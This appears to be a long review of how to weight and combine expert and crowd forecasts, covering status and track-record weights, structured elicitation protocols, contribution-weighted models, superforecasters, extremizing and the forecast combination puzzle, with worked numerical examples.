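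Experienced people are sometimes more willing to leave a question unanswered. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (2016), 47 people compared pictures of bumblebees and judged whether they showed the same species. People with more years of experience said "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54) and gave fewer wrong answers, but fewer right ones too. A system that forces everyone to answer would lose the information in those "don't know" responses.

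### When status carries information

Experience improves judgement when people quickly learn whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where forecasters put their names to predictions and see the outcome within days. Experience in such a field roughly indicates how much practice with feedback someone has had. Status is therefore most informative in these fields, but an aggregator also needs it least there, because past forecasts are easiest to look up and score.

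Status can also help decide who should be on the panel. Experts generally give better estimates within their own field than lay people do, and the workshops don't contradict this, because they compared people who mostly had some relevant training. Picking members by status within a field is riskier. On four of the nuclear panels, Cooke and colleagues removed the experts whom no other member had cited. The equal-weight pool's calibration score fell on two panels, rose on one and stayed the same on the fourth.

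If no test is possible, there is still a reasonable argument for giving status a little weight. Citation weights cost almost nothing and beat equal weights on most of the nuclear panels, and the pooled correlation from the workshops is probably above zero. Cooke and colleagues add that a cheap, reliable method would be very welcome where nobody can pay for a full study.

But evidence this weak justifies only small differences in weight. Suppose experts' typical errors vary by about 30% and status has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy. An expert who is one standard deviation above a colleague in status would have errors about 6% smaller on average. If the two experts' errors are independent, the best weights are about 53% for the higher-status expert and 47% for the other. These studies don't support giving the head of an institute four times the weight of a local gauge keeper.

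Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, go further and advise against unequal weights based on anything except past performance on similar tasks. They support this with the citation study, although citation weights did better than equal weights on most of its panels. Their advice is more cautious than the evidence requires, but the gain from mild status weights would be small.

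### Estimating alone, then discussing

Discussion is another way to use differences in knowledge. The experts hear each other's reasons and decide for themselves whether to change their minds, rather than having a formula give some of them more weight. The danger is that they defer to whoever is most senior or forceful.

The IDEA protocol tries to get the benefit without the deference. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Burgman's workshops followed much the same steps:

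1. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates, and the experts discuss their evidence and what the question means.
3. Each expert gives a second estimate, which the others don't see.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, usually equal weights.

To estimate a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how sure they are that their range contains the true value. The analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a range of 20 to 40 with a best guess of 30 and is 70% sure, the analyst can stretch it to a 90% range of about 17 to 43.

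The protocol differs from the older Delphi method, in which experts remain anonymous and see each other's answers without talking directly. It also doesn't require the group to agree, so the experts' final estimates can still differ.

Discussion could make experts' errors more correlated. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this with forecasts of geopolitical events. It found a modest loss of independence, but the groups' accuracy improved by more than enough to make up for it.

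Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of Burgman's workshops. On frog biology, several of the most experienced people improved a lot once the group had clarified the questions, which is why the correlation between status and accuracy rose from −0.19 to 0.47. They may have done poorly at first because they misread the questions, not because they lacked knowledge. If so, a written test without discussion could underrate such experts.

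### Discussion compared with performance weights

Hanea and colleagues studied discussion and performance weights in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 people working in groups of about ten each answered at least one of 155 questions. From the third year, the researchers put the best forecasters from the previous year into a special group without telling them.

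They had enough data to calculate classical-model weights in only one year, 2013–14, and did so for the special group. The weighted forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than the group's simple average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weights were also tested on the same data used to calculate them, which worked in their favor. But the group's members had all been selected for doing well before, so they probably differed less in skill, which would leave less for the weights to exploit.

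The special group is itself an out-of-sample test of past performance. It did better than the ordinary groups in each year it existed, although the 2013–14 difference was not significant either.

Most participants' Brier scores improved between their first and second estimates. People who posted more comments and shared more sources also had significantly better scores. Neither result proves that discussion was the cause. No control group gave two estimates without talking, so a second look at the question might have been enough to improve the scores. The most active members may also have scored better because they were the most diligent forecasters.

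Hanea and colleagues measured the gain from discussion on individuals and the gain from weights on a group average that already included the effects of discussion, so their study doesn't show which improved accuracy more. Discussion improved accuracy more consistently in their data, though.

*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, a study for the Australian Department of Defence, measured both on one panel. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues asked specialists how many aircraft of a new type the country could expect to lose, and included 14 usable seed questions. Before discussion, a typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth 36% of the time. Merging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights raised this to 93%, but the merged ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's.

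The table shows what discussion and performance weights each added.

| | Discussion (effect on individuals) | Performance weights (effect on the pool, before discussion) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | Seven of nine experts moved closer to the truth, typically by 8% of the error scale | At most 3% of the error scale closer than with equal weights |
| Share of 90% ranges containing the truth | Up by 18 points for a typical improving expert | No change |
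| Width of ranges | Less informative overall for most experts | Narrower by 8% to 18% of the full span of answers |

Discussion improved accuracy more, while performance weights mainly narrowed the ranges. The comparison slightly disadvantages the weights, because averaging had already cancelled many of the individual errors that discussion can correct. But it also favors them, because they were again tested in-sample. With nine experts, the result suggests what each step does but doesn't give a reliable size for either effect.

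### Consensus instead of a formula

Groups using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, go further than those using IDEA and try to agree on one distribution. Experts first give their own judgements and then discuss them. The facilitator can ask what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion to agree.

The three specialists in the motor neurone disease trial used SHELF on the same ten seed questions they had already answered alone. Williams and colleagues compared the group's distributions with the results of two formulas. For the classical model, they set the weights for each question using the other nine.

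| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model gave the most accurate medians, and SHELF had the best scores for whole distributions. The median result is fragile because some questions asked for percentages and others for cases per 100,000 people, but the squared errors were not rescaled. A few questions with large numbers could therefore have determined the ranking.

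SHELF also had the advantage that its answers came after a discussion, with a facilitator present to explain the questions, while the two formulas used answers the experts had given alone. A fairer test would have the experts revise their answers privately after the discussion, then combine those answers with each formula. Without such a test, we can't tell whether agreeing on a distribution improved the answers more than discussion alone would have.

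The weights depended heavily on a few questions. The classical model gave one expert no weight, mostly because of four questions that asked for cases per 100,000. Without those four, the expert would have received 45%, the largest share on the panel. Williams and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scale may have hurt this expert's answers. After the group discussion, the expert's views moved closer to the others'.

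Hanea and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no comparison with enough experts to show which of the classical model, IDEA and SHELF works best.

### Who takes part and what they answer

The people in these studies volunteered. The defence researchers invited 113 people, and 23 agreed to take part. Experts who decline may be too busy, or they may not want colleagues to see them fail a test. The studies will make status look more informative than it is if senior people with weak judgement stay away, and less informative than it is if the best senior people are too busy to take part.

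A panel can shrink further if experts cheat or make innocent mistakes. Of the 20 defence experts who completed both rounds, 11 had looked up or already knew at least one source for the seed questions. Some had misread the instructions and opened links they were supposed to leave alone. The researchers dropped all 11 from the analysis, leaving nine experts, all men.

Seed questions may also be easier than the targets, or call for a different skill. Most of the defence seeds concerned past events with published answers. For the targets, experts had to predict how many aircraft Australia would lose to causes such as inexperienced crews, and its forces had never flown that type of aircraft. Long experience might matter more on the targets than on the seeds. A weak link between status and seed scores therefore doesn't prove that status is useless on the targets, but no scored answers support relying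 on it there.

### What performance weights cost

Seed questions take a lot of the experts' time. The defence panel answered 15 seeds alongside 17 target questions, and the motor neurone disease panel answered ten seeds and five targets. Hanea and colleagues report advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, though some analysts ask many more. At 20 a day, 15 seeds would leave room for five targets. Experts' reluctance seems a smaller obstacle than one might expect, since only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers.

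Analysts also have to find suitable questions. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues used 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Although scientists monitor the reef closely, it was hard to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months. The analysis was also slow, and the standard software made it difficult to record the steps so that others could repeat them.

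Small technical choices affected the results. The classical model needs a continuous distribution, but the true answer to two of the reef questions was zero. When the researchers replaced those zeros with a tiny positive number, the typical calibration score of most pools rose from about 0.36 to more than 0.53. They recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero.

In-sample tests on eight groups, with 58 experts in total, showed a modest improvement from performance weights. Most versions of these weights had the same typical calibration score as equal weights, but they narrowed the ranges by about 10% of the full span of answers. Optimised weights sometimes gave worse best estimates than the middle-ranked individual did.

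As in Colson and Cooke's panels, merging the experts' distributions worked better than averaging the ends of their ranges. With equal weights, the typical combined score was 0.41 for merging and 0.14 for averaging. The best version of performance weights reached 0.60.

Earlier, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) had checked whether credentials could replace a test on the reef questions. Among 76 participants, age, title (such as Dr or Mr), type of employer and previous work as an adviser made no clear difference to performance. People with at least one publication were better calibrated than those with none, but this was one difference among about 20 comparisons and may have been due to chance.

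Hemming and colleagues leave decision-makers to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile. They point to studies of invasive species in the Great Lakes, where researchers could justify testing their experts because the fisheries were so valuable and a lawsuit over mismanagement was plausible.

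## Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, organisers ask a large crowd about events that will be settled within weeks or months, then score everyone when the outcomes are known. Each target question, once settled, helps set the forecasters' weights for new questions. Tournaments avoid two problems with professional panels, which rarely learn the answers to their target questions and score each expert on only a few seed questions.

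Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team collected forecasts on 482 questions whose outcomes became known. Track records are much more reliable when they cover many questions. Even on 130 independent questions, someone who is right 70% of the time would usually score between 62% and 78%, a much narrower range than on a ten-question test.

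### Weighting people by their contribution

An accurate forecaster adds little to a crowd that already knows the same things. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore weight people by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. For yes-or-no events, their contribution-weighted model works like this:

1. Average everyone's forecasts of an event and score the result as 100 − 100 × Brier score. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% always scores 75.
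2. Leave one person out, average the remaining forecasts and score that average too. The person's contribution is the first score minus the second.
3. Average each person's contributions over all the events they forecast. This is their contribution score.
4. Give no weight to anyone whose contribution score is zero or negative. Divide each of the other scores by their total to get the weights.
5. Use these weights in a linear pool for the next event.

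Here is an invented example with three people and two events.

| Forecaster | Event 1 (did not happen) | Event 2 (happened) | Own average score | Contribution score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 91 | 11.1 | 83% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 73.5 | −8.0 | 0% |
| C | 10% | no forecast | 99 | 2.3 | 17% |

On event 2, A and B average 50%, which scores 75. Without A, the forecast would have been 30% and scored 51, so A added 24 points. On event 1, A lowered the crowd's score by 1.75 points. C has the best score of the three, but only because C skipped the hard question. If A now gives a new event a 60% chance and C gives it 20%, the combined forecast is 53%.

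Someone who always repeats the crowd's average has a contribution score of zero, however accurate the crowd is. The method therefore partly accounts for correlated errors, which the classical model ignores.

It also gives people who know how it works a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine people give an event a 60% chance on average, and a tenth person believes the chance is 65%. The tenth person's expected contribution is highest when the crowd's average is as close as possible to 65%. Moving the average to 65% would take a forecast of 110%, so their best answer is 100%.

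### Why raw past scores did worse than equal weights

Budescu and Chen first tested the model on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events. They calculated weights for the 420 people who had answered at least ten events. They left out each event in turn and predicted it using weights calculated from the other events. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores and compares each with the simple average of the 420 people's forecasts.

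| Method | People with weight | Brier score | Compared with the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.117 | 28% better |
| Equal weights for positive contributors | 220 | 0.135 | 17% better |
| Equal weights | 420 | 0.163 | – |
| Weights from past scores, best scorers only | 220 | 0.199 | 22% worse |
| Weights from past scores | 420 | 0.227 | 39% worse |

About 60% of the model's gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from giving the included people different weights. The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. The gain fell to 7% when Budescu and Chen repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score.

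Weighting by past scores did surprisingly badly. Budescu and Chen explain that people's forecasts tend to be highly correlated. Nearly everyone does well on the same events and badly on the same others, so a person's average score is a poor measure of how they differ from the crowd. The volunteers also chose their own questions and answered 23 on average, so someone could score high by picking easy ones, like C in the example. Contribution scores avoid this problem because they compare each person with the crowd on the same events.

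This explains why past scores were a poor guide, but not why weighting by them did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen add that a few extreme forecasts can distort a person's score, and the worst cases in their data support this. On the median event, the pool of the 220 best scorers did slightly better than the simple average. But on its worst event, the pool gave the wrong outcome a probability of about 95%, while the simple average never gave a wrong outcome more than 76%. A few people who had been confident and right on easy events probably got too much weight and were then confident and wrong on a hard one.

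The study is therefore strong evidence against weighting people by raw scores on different sets of questions, but much weaker evidence against weighting them by track records that adjust for question difficulty.

### New events and economic forecasts

Leaving out one event at a time lets later outcomes set the weights for earlier events. Budescu and Chen avoided this in a further test on 90 new events, updating the weights after every outcome and using them only for later events. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90. Budescu and Chen report an average improvement of 39%, but their mean scores, 87.9 against 83.6, imply about 26% by the formula they used in the first test.

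By that formula, contribution weights improved the Brier score by 48% on military events, 44% on political events and 14% on policy, but made almost no difference on business. On the 16 economic events, they made the score about a third worse. Sixteen events are too few to rule out bad luck, but economics had also shown the smallest gain in the first test.

Budescu and Chen's second study used forecasts by professional economists from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. From 1999 to 2011, an average of 47 people per quarter gave probabilities for seven ranges of inflation and of GDP growth. Each year, Budescu and Chen recalculated the contribution scores using data from all earlier years. Giving each of the seven ranges the same probability would score 57.1 on their scale, where higher is better.

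| Method | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors | 60.3 | 54.4 |
| Contribution weights | 61.0 | 54.5 |

On GDP growth, every method did worse than the uniform guess. Weighting the forecasters helped slightly but could not make up for their lack of knowledge.

On inflation, a simple average of the six top contributors scored best, at 62.6. In groups of fewer than 16 people, equal weights did better than contribution weights, and groups of one or two did worse than the full crowd. Budescu and Chen picked the best group size after comparing the results, so an aggregator that chooses a size in advance will probably gain less.

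### Averaging a small selected group

The result fits earlier work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, which ranked people by past accuracy and took a plain average of the top few people's judgments. The method uses past performance only to choose the group, so there are no individual weights to estimate.

A small group can be enough because each person added to an average reduces its error by less than the one before. Suppose everyone's errors have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The average of k people then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k, which is 0.60 for five people and 0.51 for fifty. The other 45 people reduce the variance by only 15%. If the five best have individual error variances at least 15% below the crowd's, and their errors are no more correlated, their average is at least as accurate as the average of all fifty.

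Mannes and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average individual's error, so lower is better. The results for small groups are averages over groups of two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
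| Best person on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group, chosen on the latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small groups were much more accurate than the single best person. Their advantage over the full average was modest. Among the four comparisons in the table, it was statistically significant only for economic forecasts by groups chosen on the latest results. The best group size also varied. Mannes and colleagues needed three economists to beat the full average when they used only the latest results, and six when they used the longer record.

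People tend to choose groups that are too small. In another experiment, 80 students relied on forecasts of US interest rates from 11 economists and earned money for accuracy. Students who could choose either one economist or the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Students who could choose any group most often picked two economists. Always using the latest top two would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.46 for the top six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

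In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied a fantasy soccer contest and also found that smaller groups chosen in advance could beat the whole crowd.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament, tried selection on a much larger scale. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group to become superforecasters after each season of about nine months. Forecasters qualified by Brier score in most groups and by earnings in prediction markets. In the main version of the programme, superforecasters worked in teams of 12 to 16, shared information and gave individual forecasts.

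A forecaster who skipped a question received the average score of the others in their group on it, so nobody could reach the top just by choosing easy questions. The raw scores in Budescu and Chen's study had the weakness of allowing this.

The project's algorithm combined the individual forecasts in three steps:

1. Keep only the most recent forecasts. In the final season, this meant the latest 20% for ordinary teams and the latest 73% for superforecasters.
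2. Take a weighted average. Past accuracy mattered most, and the most accurate person got about 16 times the median forecaster's weight in ordinary teams and 13 times in superforecaster teams. Frequent updating, time spent on the site and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge also raised a person's weight.
3. Extremize the result, which means pushing it away from 50%.

The researchers chose all of these settings from earlier seasons, so the final season was an out-of-sample test.

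### Extremizing

If p is the weighted average, the extremized forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds of p by a. When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. The project used 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns a 70% forecast into 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turns it into 75%.

Extremizing makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds and five people each see a separate, independent clue that would justify a forecast of 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the five clues together justify a forecast of almost 99%, but the average of the five forecasts is still 70%. If all five people had seen the same clue, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The smaller setting for superforecasters may be partly due to their sharing information, which gave them more evidence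 in common.

The adjustment increases the penalty for a wrong forecast. Raising an average forecast from 70% to 78% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.61 if it doesn't. This improves the expected score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than 74% of the time. An aggregator can check this only with a record of past averages and outcomes.

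### What selection and the algorithm added

Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's methods on 136 questions in the final season. They also ran prediction markets, in which people used play money to trade contracts that paid $100 if an event happened, so a price of $30 corresponded to a forecast of about 30%. The Brier scores below are on a scale from 0 to 2, double the scale used so far.

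| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of team forecasts | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Full algorithm on team forecasts | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |

Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than using a better method to combine their forecasts. Superforecasters' scores were 20% to 27% better than ordinary forecasters', whichever method was used to combine their forecasts, while the full algorithm improved on the simple average by 11% for ordinary teams and 6% for superforecasters. A simple average of superforecasters was more accurate than the full algorithm applied to a crowd three times as large. Even random samples of two superforecaster teams, about 26 people in total, had an average score of 0.176.

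The algorithm's gain comes from recency, accuracy weights and extremizing together. The best evidence on the separate effect of any of them comes from the superforecasters' market. Extremizing its prices with the setting that worked best the season before improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, or 7%. That is about as much as the whole algorithm added to the superforecasters' team forecasts, which suggests that accuracy weights added little once the project had selected the best people. But market prices and team averages are different kinds of forecast, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

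Selection also doesn't fully explain the gap between superforecasters and others. Superforecasters had at least one season of practice, whereas 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season. They also worked with other strong forecasters and could attend workshops paid for by the project. But superforecasters in their own market worked alone and still did 20% better than the ordinary market, which suggests that teamwork doesn't account for the whole gap.

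In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on the project's data by keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only which ones counted. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question and compared the combined forecast from all 30 with one from the top 10 or 20. Ranking people by their accuracy in the previous season was among the most effective ways to select forecasts, as was using an AI system's scores for their written explanations. Selection improved the accuracy of the mean more than that of the median, probably because the median already limits the influence of bad forecasts.

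The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from being better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their combined forecasts were about as well calibrated as the ordinary crowd's. This is a reason to be cautious about the classical model, whose weights depend mainly on calibration. However, the comparison used each crowd's forecasts after they had been averaged and extremized, and individual experts may differ more in calibration.

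Track record again predicted accuracy better than status did. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which superforecasters were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

### Polls and prediction markets

Prediction markets give some traders more weight than others, because confident traders can bet more and those who have been right before have more money to bet. An aggregator who uses the market price therefore doesn't have to calculate weights.

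*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an earlier experiment from the same tournament, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls that asked for probabilities directly. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been more accurate, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

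In the final season, the difference between markets and team polls was not statistically significant. By then the project had switched to a market in which a computer program was always available to trade. In a randomised comparison the season before, this design did better than a market where people could trade only with each other, scoring 0.211 against 0.245 (lower is better). Much of the polls' earlier advantage may therefore have come from the weaker design of the earlier market.

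### How well skill persists

Selecting people by past performance works only if good forecasters stay good, and one success is weak evidence that they will. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. Mannes and colleagues report that he ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation for the next six months.

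Longer track records are more reliable. Among people in the Good Judgment Project's ordinary polls, Atanasov and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between rankings in one season and the next. The correlations for market earnings were only 0.25 and 0.18, possibly because a single large bet can decide a trader's result. Even so, superforecasters who had qualified through markets went on to do as well as those who had newly qualified through polls.

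Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a forecaster's accuracy in one season and their accuracy in the next. But past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with how well a single forecast did against the crowd.

Both figures can be right because the outcome of one event is mostly luck from the forecaster's point of view. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a good forecaster says 10% while a weaker one says 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the good forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.08. If it does, the weaker forecaster's score is better by 0.32. The good forecaster's score is better by 0.04 on average, but worse for about one event in ten. Over 100 independent events of this kind, the good forecaster would almost certainly have the better average score.

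Suppose a person's skill has a correlation of 0.16 with their score on any single forecast, so that skill explains less than 3% of the variation in scores. If everyone makes 90 independent forecasts a season, most of the luck averages out. The correlation between one season's average and the next is then 0.70, while the correlation between a season's average and one later forecast is 0.13. Karvetski and colleagues found the same two figures, although their two measures of accuracy differed slightly.

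Track records are still worth using despite the low figure, because an aggregator applies its weights to many questions and a small average advantage adds up. However, the low figure does mean that one bad forecast is a poor reason to stop listening to someone.

The 0.70 figure probably overstates how well accuracy itself persists. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, so steady participation in both seasons raised the correlation. The 0.37 and 0.44 figures are probably too low, because Atanasov and colleagues left out everyone who became a superforecaster, which narrowed the range of skill.

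Contribution scores also persist. In the central bank data, 31% of forecasters improved the crowd's inflation forecast in more than 80% of quarters, and 36% did so in fewer than 20%. Budescu and Chen also found that some people's contributions improved over the years while others' got worse, which is a reason to keep updating the weights.

The weights may work without a long track record or a large crowd. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) report in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* that the model still worked well on the tournament's data with fewer people and less information about their past performance. It also worked well when the researchers added hypothetical forecasters who were trying to do harm.

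### Whether skill transfers to other subjects

A good record in one field is less useful in another. In the central bank data, 27% of forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts of both inflation and GDP growth, 32% improved neither, and 41% improved only one. The two results therefore matched for 59% of people, when about half would match by chance. On the volunteer website, skill transferred better between military, policy and political events, but some events counted under more than one subject, which would make skill seem to transfer more than it did.

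Superforecasters, who earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, have struggled to predict AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

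The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* allows a more direct comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
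|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Weighting the two groups equally would have given these outcomes an average probability of 17%. Giving superforecasters 80% of the weight because of their record in geopolitics would have lowered it to 13%.

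Faster progress in language models affected all four questions, so they are not independent evidence. Superforecasters did better than experts on some climate questions, where change was slower than expected. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

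Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. An aggregator should therefore consider including a simple statistical forecast among the forecasts it combines.

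People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey answer was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where their prediction was 20 points too low.

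Skill at forecasting AI may not transfer to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay known for its predictions about AI. The essay's technical predictions mostly came true, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. This is only one set of predictions, but it is a reason to keep separate track records for technical and political questions.

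The same problem now applies to AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He argues that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other types of question, such as conditional forecasts, which might ask how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Skill transfer from short-term to long-term questions is the hardest kind to check. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so weighting participants by their short-term accuracy would probably change the combined estimates very little. The finding doesn't show whether accurate short-term forecasters are better at judging distant risks, because nobody can score the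 2100 estimates yet.

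## Archives of routine economic and epidemic forecasts

Central banks survey economists every quarter, and US researchers collected forecasts every week during the COVID-19 pandemic. In these archives, forecasters answer the same question repeatedly. To see how a weighting scheme would have performed in real use, an analyst can replay an archive in date order, setting the weights each time from the outcomes known by then. In many of these replays, performance weights fail to beat a simple average.

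### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. The advisers were statistical models based on individual predictors, up to 73 per country. The models varied a lot in accuracy between periods and countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that predicted growth from its own past values. Combinations of the models often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, had weights that depended least on each model's recent accuracy.

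*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming the puzzle, although others had noticed it decades earlier. In 1989, Clemen asked why the simple average works so well and when other methods do better.

Stock and Watson found their result hard to explain if economic relationships stay the same over time, because a good record should then be a reason to expect good forecasts. If the relationships keep changing, a model's recent success may be a poor guide to its next forecast.

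Smith and Wallis (2009) offered a different answer in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argued that short records give poor estimates of the weights, and supported this with simulations and a re-analysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Their results also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors when estimating weights.

An analyst who suspects that conditions have changed can discard old data, but the shorter record makes the experts' weights less reliable.

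Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best possible weights are not much better than equal ones. Elliott and Liao (2025) examined this condition in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*. They used forecasts of US economic growth from a survey that began in 1968, and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 forecast periods in common. Out of sample, the simple average beat the estimated optimal weights in about half of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent groups would, but the result shows no general advantage for either method.

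The forecasters were also very similar. Every pair had positively correlated errors, most of them highly correlated, and most pairs had similar error variances. Elliott and Liao tried to remove shocks that nobody could have predicted by comparing each forecast with a simple statistical estimate of the best possible forecast. If that estimate missed something all the economists knew, they would look more alike than they were.

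Elliott and Liao then asked how badly the simple average could do if all forecasters were equally accurate, no errors were negatively correlated and no optimal weight was negative. In the worst case, the best weights drop some forecasters and weight the rest equally. Suppose forecasters A and B have independent errors with a variance of 1. C and D are just as accurate, but their errors are nearly identical and have a correlation of 0.5 with those of both A and B. Averaging all four forecasts gives an error variance of about 0.625, while averaging only A and B gives 0.5.

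Unpredictable shocks make this difference matter less. If they add 1 to both variances, the totals are 1.625 and 1.5. By Elliott and Liao's formula, an analyst who had to estimate the four weights would then need about 36 past forecasts, or nine years of a quarterly survey, just to match the simple average.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a third account. It argues that when two combinations use the same models with different weights, uncertainty in the models can keep tests from detecting even large differences caused by the weights. A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

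### The European Central Bank's survey

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, asked whether anything could beat the simple average of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They tried five kinds of method:

- trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme forecasts
- principal components, which summarise the main patterns that the forecasts share
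- weights based on past performance
- optimal weights estimated by least squares
- Bayesian shrinkage

When the survey was replayed in date order, only a few schemes for combining forecasts beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

With so many schemes, some could succeed by luck. Genre and colleagues allowed for this with White's reality check, which tests whether the best scheme did better than the best of many useless schemes would be expected to do. After this correction, they cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements would last.

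Other analyses of the survey also found a stronger case for unequal weights when forecasting inflation. Budescu and Chen's contribution weights helped more with inflation than with GDP growth, and Huang and colleagues needed fewer past judgments to trust optimal weights for inflation than for unemployment. These analyses use much of the same data, so they don't show that the pattern would hold in another period.

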